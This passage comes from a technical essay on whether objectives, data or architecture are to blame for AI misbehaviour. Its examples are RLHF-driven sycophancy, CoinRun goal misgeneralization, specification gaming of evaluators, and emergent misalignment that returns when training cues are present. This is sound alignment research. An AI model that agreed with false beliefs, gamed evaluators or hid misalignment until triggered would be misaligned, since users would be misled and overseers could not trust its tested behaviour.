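Only the product of p(x) and ℓ(x) matters, so a developer can double an example's influence either by doubling its loss or by adding a second copy of it. Suppose a model has to give one prediction for three measurements, 1, 2 and 6. With squared error, the best prediction is the average, 3. It becomes (1 + 2 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 3.75 whether the developer doubles the loss on the last measurement or includes that measurement twice in the dataset.

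With small random batches, the two methods give slightly different models because the copies usually land in different batches, but both still minimize the same objective. This is why LeCun could regard showing a model every category equally often as a remedy for data bias, while Rubinsteyn could call it an algorithmic choice.

We can also turn a penalty into data. Ridge regression keeps a model's coefficients small by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the squared error. Suppose a model predicts y as β times x, and the only observation is x = 2, y = 6. Without a penalty, the best β is 3. With λ = 4, the model minimizes

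(6 − 2β)² + 4β²,

which is smallest at β = 1.5. Now suppose we drop the penalty and add an invented observation, x = 2, y = 0. Its squared error is (0 − 2β)² = 4β², so the total is the same as before and β is again 1.5. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) proves the general result, which needs one invented observation for each coefficient. These observations express a prior belief that the coefficients are close to zero.

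In this example, we could even move the restriction into the architecture. A model that cannot represent any β above 1.5 would also end up at 1.5, because the error keeps falling as β rises to 3.

Random noise in the inputs looks like a change to the data, but it too can act as a penalty. If the noise ε has an average of zero and a variance of σ², the average squared error of the same simple model is

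E[(y − β(x + ε))²] = (y − βx)² + σ²β².

The last term is a ridge penalty. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes how training on many randomly shifted copies of each data point has the same effect.

For a neural network f, the result is only approximate. If the noise is small, the average squared error is about

(y − f(x))² + σ²f′(x)² − σ²(y − f(x))f″(x),

where f′ is the slope of the network's output and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The last term can be negative without limit, which makes the formula hard to use directly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for training purposes we need only a term with first derivatives. Roughly, a well-fitted network's errors average out to zero at each input, so the last term disappears. The remaining penalty, σ²f′(x)², favors smooth functions, whose output changes little when the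 input changes slightly.

*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) finds a similar penalty when developers train on altered copies of their examples. The penalty's strength depends on the training data, so it is hard to assign to either the objective or the data.

### The same chatbot with different shares

Suppose the company's dataset contains each piece of dangerous medical advice once, and its loss function counts medical examples double because the company wants a chatbot that knows medicine. The rate of harmful answers is 40%. It would be 0% if the company either weighted all examples equally or removed the dangerous advice. If we hold the network fixed, the objective and the data each have a Shapley value of 20 percentage points.

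A second company puts two copies of every medical example in its dataset, weights all examples equally, and ends up with the same chatbot. But its objective is already the reference version, so all 40 points go to the data and none to the objective.

We can't determine by experiment which split is correct, because both companies would get the same results. Either removing the dangerous advice or halving the influence of medical examples would end the harm. The companies differ only in whether they count halving that influence as a change to the objective or to the data. Even removing an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero in the loss.

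In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) avoid separating the objective from the data by treating a loss function and a data distribution together as a single "proxy" for what the developer wants. One of their examples is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. The training loss can favor model A over model B because A predicts human driving on wide roads slightly better, even though A handles rare hazards much worse.

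Suppose, with invented numbers, that one scene in 10,000 contains a hazard. A's loss is 0.01 lower than B's in each ordinary scene and 50 higher in the hazard scene. Over all 10,000 scenes, A's total loss is lower by about 100 − 50 = 50. If the developer triples the weight of the hazard scene or includes it three times, B's total loss is lower by about 50 instead. We could say either that the original loss penalized dangerous driving too little or that the data contained too few hazards.

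Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training on many such proxies, each with its own limit on acceptable loss, so better imitation on ordinary roads cannot make up for hitting obstacles. This may be a good way to train a car, but it means no longer trying to divide responsibility between loss and data.

### Reward models

Chatbot developers usually can't write a formula for a good answer, so many of them build an objective out of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this takes three steps:

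1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).
3. The chatbot learns to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

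Suppose a user states a false belief. Answer a agrees with the user and answer b corrects the mistake. If people choose a three times out of four, the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a formula for the ideal result of the third step:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)).

π₀(y) is the original chatbot's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the trained chatbot's probability, and β is the strength of the training. If the original chatbot gave both answers equally often and β is 2, the odds of agreeing become e^(2 ln 3) = 9 to 1. The trained chatbot agrees with the false belief 90% of the time, although people preferred that answer only 75% of the time.

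A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model. We can derive it by solving the formula for the score:

r(y) = (1/β) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + c,

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so c cancels:

r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) [ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) − ln(π(b) / π₀(b))].

The right-hand side contains only the chatbot's probabilities, so developers can train the chatbot directly to predict people's choices. In the example, the difference must again be ln 3, which gives odds of 9 to 1 and the same 90% rate. In practice, the results can differ, partly because a reward model also scores new answers that the chatbot writes during training, while basic DPO uses only the answers people compared.

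Biased comparisons can be a fault of the data or of the objective, depending on the training method. In RLHF, they are data for the reward model, whose scores are the chatbot's objective. In DPO, they are data for the chatbot. A company that switched from RLHF to DPO could therefore move the fault from "objective" to "data" without changing the comparisons. An objective can also affect later data, as at OpenAI, where a reward shaped outputs that later became training data.

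Researchers differ on whether to attribute a learned reward model's faults to the objective or the data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats such a model as a misspecified objective because it remains an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Shapira and colleagues trace a reward model's bias to the human preferences it learned from. They would blame the specification if the reward were supposed to check correctness directly, as a proof checker does.

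They also measured the bias. They took prompts containing a false belief, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

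Although Shapira and colleagues locate the cause in the data, their remedy changes the objective. They would subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of ln 3 would cancel the difference in scores and return the chatbot to agreeing half the time. Comparisons in which people chose the two answers equally often would have had the same effect. Solving the problem by changing the objective therefore doesn't show that the objective caused it.

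### Outer and inner misalignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, divide failures into outer misalignment, where the objective fails to capture what the developers want, and inner misalignment, where the objective is right but the model learns to pursue something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the idea of inner alignment for models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. Many researchers now use it more broadly.

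The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes goal misspecification from goal misgeneralization. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Exploiting a flawed objective in this way is also called specification gaming. The report's example of misgeneralization is an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game.

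### The CoinRun experiment

The game, CoinRun, comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin provides the only reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and the agents had learned to go right.

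A simple success rate can hide this failure, because the coin is often on the agent's path. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving rightward after passing it.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly increased how often the agents pursued the coin, and larger shares helped more. The difference in reward was probably small. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points, and an agent that ignores it still picks it up in 55% of the levels where its position is random. If the agent never fails otherwise, its average reward is

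0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91,

compared with 10 for an agent that always seeks the coin.

The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere during training, either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. But the variety needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on the cheese's location until it could appear in quite a large area.

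### Two descriptions of the same failure

The usual account of CoinRun is that the reward was correct but the training data lacked levels with the coin anywhere other than the far right. We could also blame the objective. Training maximizes the average reward over the training levels, and that average was the same for an agent that sought the coin and one that went right. Moving the coin in 2% of levels adds the missing data and also changes the objective, because the two agents then earn different average rewards.

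A programmer might mistakenly reward reaching the end of the level instead of reaching the coin. If the coin is at the end of every training level, both rewards arrive at the same moment, so training with the same random seed would produce exactly the same agent. The two rewards differ only on levels that training never included. The agent's failure to seek the coin would count as outer misalignment because the reward was wrong, even though the same behavior counts as inner misalignment in the real experiment, where the reward was right.

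| Reward | Coin always at the end | Coin sometimes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| For the coin | Goes right | Usually seeks the coin |
| For reaching the end | Goes right | Goes right |

The second row is a prediction, since Langosco and colleagues did not test this reward. If it is correct, the Shapley value also divides responsibility differently for the identical agents. In the real experiment, only the levels differ from the version that works (the top right cell), so the data get all the responsibility. For the imagined programmer, either the wrong reward or the unvaried levels alone would cause the failure, so each gets half.

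The reward and levels also don't explain why the agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin, since both strategies scored equally well. The choice depends on the inductive biases of the architecture and optimizer, meaning the patterns they favor. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or provide more frequent feedback.

They found a sign of such biases inside the CoinRun agent. The part that estimated future reward gave the highest value to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the part that chose the moves took the agent through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall. The two parts had apparently learned different goals from the same levels.

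In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than color for agents trained to find colored objects in mazes.

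Brown and Young also trained agents on one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, and reversing the stages could greatly change the agent's final preferences when the two objects shared a feature. This makes the boundary between objective and data harder to draw, because the data from the first stage are part of the model that starts the second. Anyone who compares objectives and data in the second stage alone could overlook the earlier data.

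### The dispute over outer and inner

John Wentworth argued in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) that CoinRun-like failures are failures of outer alignment. On Wentworth's definition, outer alignment requires that any system that performs well in training also performs well in use. An agent that always moves right gets full reward in training but fails afterward, so the training setup is misaligned. Inner misalignment can then occur only if training fails to find the best-scoring behavior.

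A commenter objected that this would make almost every failure an outer alignment failure, since developers can never reproduce every real situation in training. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction, replied that outer alignment was meant to concern only the objective function, not the training data. Wentworth accepted this as a reasonable way to divide the problem but found the names misleading. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether the training environment is part of the objective.

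In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo tried to distinguish the two kinds of misalignment by their causes. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards mainly caused it, and inner if inductive biases did. Ngo acknowledged that rewards and biases both contribute to everything a model does, and suggested measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. If correcting a few training examples would be enough, the failure is clearly outer.

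This works for a mislabeled example, but CoinRun is harder to classify. No sensible correction to the rewards on the original levels would separate the two goals, which suggests an inner failure. Yet adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere largely solves the problem. Each of those levels comes with its own rewards, so we are back to asking whether adding them counts as changing the rewards.

Alex Turner's more basic criticism, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), is that an objective is a tool for changing a model, so it need not be a perfect statement of what we want. The essay compares a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue it carves. A reward's effect also depends on the situation in which it is given, including the wording of the prompt, and developers use this dependence when they write "inoculation prompts".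 This fits the equivalences above, because an objective affects a model only through the adjustments it produces on particular examples. But Turner was writing about how to build safe systems, and a developer who must explain an existing failure can still ask whether a different reward would have prevented it.

Turner also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who doubts that we can generally look at a system and label its parts "outer" and "inner". Christiano uses the terms mostly to describe a two-step plan of finding an objective that captures what people want, then building a system that pursues it. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* likewise defends the terms as requirements for a safety proposal.

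In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger still distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, from inner alignment, the problem of making sure that models don't generalize in harmful ways. Hubinger thought that developers had already met the inner alignment problem but not really the outer one. The distinction is useful here because the two problems call for different research, but that doesn't mean we can divide a particular failure between them.

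### Choosing a boundary

A boundary between objective and data can be useful even if it is a convention, as long as we fix it before calculating any shares. One way to draw it is to ask what developers can change separately. In CoinRun, the reward rule and the coin's position are separate settings, so we can test each while holding the other fixed. In RLHF, a company can change the penalty in step 3 without collecting new comparisons. Naming these settings is clearer than reporting a share for "the objective" or "the data".

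Another way to draw the boundary is by who made each choice, which can put it in a different place. CoinRun's designers chose both the reward and the coin's usual position, so this method would group the two settings together. With a reward model, one group of people may have compared the answers while another decided how strongly to train on the scores, so it could separate those two decisions.

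If responsibility is divided by person, the two companies with identical chatbots can also have different shares, because their suppliers and engineers did different things. Suppose a supplier provides the medical dataset and the company's engineers set the weights. If the supplier delivers each example once and the engineers double its weight, each side gets 20 of the 40 points. If the supplier delivers every example twice and the engineers use equal weights, the supplier gets all 40.

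## What do studies find when one factor is changed and the others are held fixed?

The tables for Cases 1 and 2 list results for all eight models, but researchers rarely train that many. More often they change one part of training, keep the rest the same, and see whether the misbehavior goes away. They have studied two behaviors this way in detail. One is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The other is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects.

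### How reward training increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues use their formula for RLHF, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), to work out how much sycophancy should increase. They call β, the strength of the training, the optimization pressure. The derivation is as follows:

1. A user states a false belief. Before RLHF, the chatbot agrees with probability p and corrects the user with probability 1 − p.
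2. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the correcting answers.
3. After the multiplication, the agreeing answers have a total weight of pm₁ and the correcting answers have (1 − p)m₀. The sum of the two is Z.
4. The new rate of agreement is pm₁/Z, so the increase is

pm₁/Z − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Suppose the chatbot originally agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, every correcting answer gets 0, and β is 1. Then m₁ = e ≈ 2.72, m₀ = 1 and Z = 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 ≈ 1.52. The increase is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52 ≈ 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%.

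The increase is zero if the original chatbot always agrees or never does, because p(1 − p) is then 0. It is also zero if both kinds of answer have the same rewards, because m₁ then equals m₀, or if there is no optimization pressure, because every weight is then 1. The chatbot's initial uncertainty, the reward gap and the optimization pressure are therefore each a but-for cause of the increase, like the three factors in Case 1. The Shapley value would assign each of them a third of the 24 points.

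The formula contains only the product of the reward gap and the pressure, so doubling either one raises agreement to 76%. Someone who saw only the chatbot's answers therefore also could not tell whether its reward was twice as biased or its training twice as strong.

More pressure can sometimes reduce sycophancy. Suppose one correcting answer in ten is excellent and earns a reward of 3, while the other rewards stay the same. Agreement still has the higher average reward, at 1 compared with 0.3 for correction. At a pressure of 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At a pressure of 2, it falls to 7% because the few excellent corrections dominate. An experiment at only one level of pressure could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

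### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, the largest with more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on a similar share of prompts for all three models, roughly 30–40%. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

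Shapira and colleagues got both kinds of answer by instructing a chatbot either to support the user or to put accuracy first. These instructions may also have changed the tone, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may partly have preferred an encouraging style rather than agreement itself.

Their best-of-N test, which selects the highest-scoring of N answers, increased the selection pressure by raising N while keeping the chatbot and the reward model fixed. If a chatbot agrees 30% of the time and agreeing answers always score higher, the test selects an agreeing answer whenever there is at least one. This happens 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time with two answers and 76% with four. If correcting answers always score higher, the test selects an agreeing answer only when all the answers agree, so the rate for two answers falls to 0.3² = 9%.

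The results moved in the predicted directions both on prompts where the average reward favored agreement and on the rest. This is good evidence that pressure matters and that its effect depends on the reward. The evidence about the reward is weaker, because the two groups of prompts may differ in other ways.

### Are the preference data the source?

Shapira and colleagues argue that the bias comes from the human preference data and that optimization only amplifies it. There is some support for this. When optimization pressure is weak, it affects only how much agreement changes, while the average rewards determine whether agreement rises or falls. They also prove that if a reward model fits people's choices exactly, its average reward favors agreement only when those choices do.

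But a reward model may not fit people's choices exactly. In one of the paper's counterexamples, people's choices favor agreement by 0.32 on the reward scale, while the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model favors correction by 0.07. Swapping the labels "agreeing" and "correcting" gives a case with the same numbers in which people favor correction and the reward model favors agreement. The form of the reward model can therefore produce a bias opposite to the one in the data.

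The experiments also used existing reward models and did not retrain one on less biased comparisons, so the claim about the source of the bias rests on the mathematics. Retraining could also test the researchers' conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers.

Even if the data are the source, the pressure is still a cause, because biased comparisons would not have changed the chatbot if the pressure had been zero. The labels "source" and "amplifier" describe different roles, but they don't determine how to divide the 24 points.

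### Emergent misalignment and its controls

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset in which users asked for programming help and the assistant gave them insecure code without warning them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time when asked questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Some of these answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

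Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two control datasets from that study:

| Dataset | Users ask for | Assistant gives | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

The secure dataset keeps the original requests but answers them with secure code. The educational dataset keeps the insecure code but changes the requests to give it an educational purpose, which Betley and colleagues suggested explains the code without any malicious intent. Neither the original requests nor the insecure code produced the effect alone, so it came from the combination.

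Harmless examples can also cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, caused some by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training it on popular tastes had no such effect.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, provide a larger set of comparisons. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples from each of four subjects. Every dataset had a harmful and a harmless version. They then asked general questions and had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned but coherent. The table shows the percentage of such answers:

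| Subject | Harmful data | Harmless data | Harmful data, KL penalty | Harmful data, inoculation prompt | Harmful data, 5% selected safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 16.5 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 17.9 | 1.3 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. The large ones clearly show that the harmful advice was a but-for cause. The result for code is less clear, because training on secure code instead still produced a third as much misalignment. The model's misalignment rate before any fine-tuning was only 0.1%, so the effect of the insecure code looks larger when compared with no fine-tuning than with harmless fine-tuning.

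### Adding a KL penalty

The KL penalty in the fourth column changes the objective. It measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and is zero if they are identical. The training program minimizes

prediction loss + λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty in RLHF is of the same kind, and the optimization pressure β in the sycophancy formula is the inverse of its strength. Zero pressure corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty.

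For all four subjects, the penalty removed more than 90% of the emergent misalignment, so the objective is a but-for cause of most of it, meaning that a different objective would have prevented it. But the penalty also made the model learn less from the harmful examples. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 52% to 36% on medical questions, the subject of its training, and from 23% to 9% on legal questions.

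Kaczér and colleagues tested this side effect with harmless arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at about zero. The penalty didn't stop the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, so the side effect depends on the task.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell, meaning as the model learned the narrow task better. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, which determine how large the optimizer's adjustments are at each stage. None led to a clearly better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss. A fair test of an objective should therefore compare models that have learned the narrow task equally well.

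The last column of the table suggests that a model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. For that column, Kaczér and colleagues mixed a few safe examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than an aligned model does. The model still gave misaligned answers to 52% of the medical questions, but to only 1.5% of the general ones.

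A more targeted penalty may achieve the same result. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes one that constrains selected internal features instead of all the model's predictions. In its best setting, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 97% and improved performance on the narrow task.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite a result by Soligo and others, who found that the KL penalty's protection is fragile, since the misalignment became broad again after a little more training without the penalty. Soligo's group argued that models generalize so widely because becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the parameters than becoming misaligned on one subject alone, and the result is more stable. If so, the inductive biases of training are a further cause, alongside the data and the loss.

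### Inoculation prompts

An inoculation prompt is an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior during training. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example in the insecure-code dataset, then removed it for testing. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still wrote insecure code, but it was almost never misaligned on other subjects. They suggest that the prompt makes the harmful examples less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behavior.

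Another experiment tested whether any extra text would prevent the misalignment. One effective prompt said that the model's code often contained a subtle error. A placebo prompt kept most of that wording but replaced the mention of an error with a remark that users often ask for code. The placebo did not prevent the misalignment, so the effect depended on the prompt's meaning.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a change to the data or to the method. Tan and colleagues describe it as modifying the data and consider the unchanged objective an advantage. Kaczér and colleagues list it among training methods. Under the definitions used here, prompts are part of the data.

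### Changing the model

Betley's group had found emergent misalignment most clearly in GPT-4o and much less in smaller Qwen models, which suggested that size mattered. But researchers later produced it in models with only 0.5 billion parameters by using other datasets. The small Qwen model in the table also shows a weak effect with insecure code and a strong one with bad advice, so the effect of the model depends on the data.

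Comparing GPT-4o with Qwen does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the two models also differ in their original training data and earlier safety training. Comparing sizes within a family is better but gives mixed results. Inoculation prompting was effective in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in the 7-billion-parameter version it left about half or more of the emergent misalignment, except with code, where it left just under half.

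O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried another kind of inoculation. They first trained a model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special "quarantine" mode, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with a prompt placing it in that mode. In a model with 120 billion parameters, broad misalignment outside the mode was 17%, compared with 41% for a control without the documents. The method did not work reliably in versions with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to the training settings, so the results do not show that medium-sized models are especially suited to the method.

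*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) makes three comparisons within one model family: bad with good medical advice, a base model with its instruction-trained version, and full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The base and instruction-trained models have the same architecture, so comparing them tests the effect of earlier training.

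### Separating a teacher from the data

A model can also become misaligned by learning from another model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained student models on harmless prompts with a misaligned teacher. In ordinary fine-tuning, the teacher writes the answers the student imitates, so changing the teacher also changes the data. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only supplies the probabilities it would have given each word. Those probabilities act as the objective, so researchers can change the data and keep the teacher.

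The students became misaligned even though they never trained on text from the teacher. The teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most. The data and the teacher interacted, since changing the data while keeping the same teacher altered how much misalignment the student acquired from that teacher.

Askin and colleagues also separated the effects of subject and task by combining three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing. Models trained on harmful examples of one task tended to misbehave most on that task, even when the subject changed. Changing the subject made less difference than changing the task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) likewise reports large drops in misalignment after switching the format of the training data between advice and coding.

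### Remedies that hide the behavior

These results depend on the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues repeated some of the apparent successes with cues from the training data added to the questions. For example, they asked the model to put its answer in a Python template, or changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in "I feel bored on a road trip".

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
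|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on one question |
| Educational insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The cue brings back harmful answers on a wide range of subjects, not just the insecure code or the poisonous recipes.

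Adding 10% harmless chat to the insecure-code dataset lowers GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions from about 20% to almost nothing, so the lack of harmless chat seems to be a but-for cause of the misalignment. With the Python template, however, a quarter of the answers are still misaligned. The lack of harmless chat was therefore not necessary for the behavior to occur, which the test with ordinary questions was too narrow to detect.

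The conclusion about the educational dataset needs a similar correction. The dataset's legitimate purpose seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 part of its effect was to make the misalignment depend on an educational-sounding prompt. In GPT-4o, the model Betley's group had tested, the misalignment rate with that prompt was only 0.3%, so the original conclusion holds up better for that model.

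Inoculation can have the same side effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt became misaligned again under innocent instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." In another experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on one dataset identified as Hitler in 31% of its answers when users asked for a particular format. Training with an inoculation prompt usually brought this rate close to zero, but restoring the prompt afterwards raised it to nearly 100%.

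Some remedies leave less misalignment behind. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples after fine-tuning it on insecure code reduced its misalignment rate to 0.4%, even with the Python template. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also reduced conditional misalignment, as did including written reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained inoculated models to answer the same way with and without the inoculation prompt. In three models, this brought misalignment close to zero when they restored the prompt, and it also worked against paraphrases of the prompt.

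It is still difficult to show that a remedy has removed the behavior completely. A developer who doesn't know which training examples were harmful is unlikely to guess the cue that triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues mention a case at Anthropic in which safety training eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks.

### Why these comparisons do not give shares

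In Kaczér and colleagues' medical experiment, replacing the harmful data lowers the rate by 19.8 points, and adding the KL penalty lowers it by 18.2. These reductions add up to 38 points, but there are only 19.8 points to explain, so they overlap, as in Cases 1 and 2.

To calculate Shapley values for the data and the objective, we also need the rate with both harmless data and the penalty, which the table does not include. That rate is probably close to zero, because harmless data alone gave 0%. If it is zero, the data get 10.7 points and the objective 9.1.

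Kaczér and colleagues also tested a different penalty, called LDIFS, which limits changes in the model's internal activations. It had almost no effect, and the rate with harmful medical data was 20.2%. Using LDIFS as the reference version changes the split completely:

| Reference version of the objective | Data | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with KL penalty | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| Loss with LDIFS penalty | 20.0 | −0.2 |

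Both rows explain the same misaligned model. The experiments tell us which penalty works, but not which one represents "the objective without its fault".

With three factors, changing one at a time leaves even more unknown. It requires only four models: the original and one for each replacement. In Case 2 their rates are 40%, 10%, 0% and 20%. Now suppose that the harmful data alone produced a rate of 0% instead of 10%, with every other rate in the table unchanged. A developer who changed one factor at a time would see exactly the same four results, but the Shapley values would be different:

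| Rate with harmful data only | Objective | Data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7 | 21.7 | 6.7 |
| 0% | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |

For emergent misalignment, none of these studies reports all eight combinations of harmful or harmless data, two objectives, and two architectures with the same earlier training. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues varied the pressure but did not combine this with retrained reward models and different original chatbots. A full set would also need to test each combination on questions containing cues from the training data, since a model that looks harmless on ordinary questions may misbehave when those cues are present.

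## What do data-attribution methods measure?

Retraining on a cleaned dataset can show that the data contributed to a harm, but not which examples did. Data-attribution methods estimate how a model's behavior would change if someone removed or reweighted particular training examples. Their scores do not measure how much the data are to blame, because researchers calculate each score for one objective and one architecture, and changing either can change the score.

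### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct method is to remove one training example, retrain the model and measure how much its behavior changes. This applies the but-for test to a single example, and it shows how large the effect is as well as whether there is one.

The method takes a lot of compute, since a dataset of 6,000 examples requires retraining the model 6,000 times. The results are also noisy, because models trained on the same data with different random seeds behave differently. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured this noise for image classifiers trained on random halves of a dataset. For a typical test image, the seed caused about 3.4 times as much variance in the output as the choice of half did. A single example usually matters far less than half the dataset, so a developer would have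 to average over very many runs to detect its effect.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. They give the result of a tiny change in an example's weight, and researchers then assume that removing the example has a proportional effect. The derivation is as follows:

1. Every example z has a weight, normally 1. Training finds the parameters θ that make the total weighted loss as low as possible. At that point, the slope of the total loss is zero in every direction.
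2. Raise the weight of one example by a small amount ε. This adds ε∇ℓ(z) to the slope, where ∇ℓ(z) is the slope, or gradient, of the loss on that example. The old parameters are no longer the best ones.
3. If the parameters move by Δ, the slope changes by about HΔ, where H (the Hessian) is the curvature of the total loss. The slope returns to zero when HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z).
4. Let φ be a smooth measure of the behavior. It changes by about ∇φᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the example's influence:

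−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The last term, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters. H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. ∇φ converts the parameter change into a change in behavior. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted effect of removal is the influence with its sign reversed.

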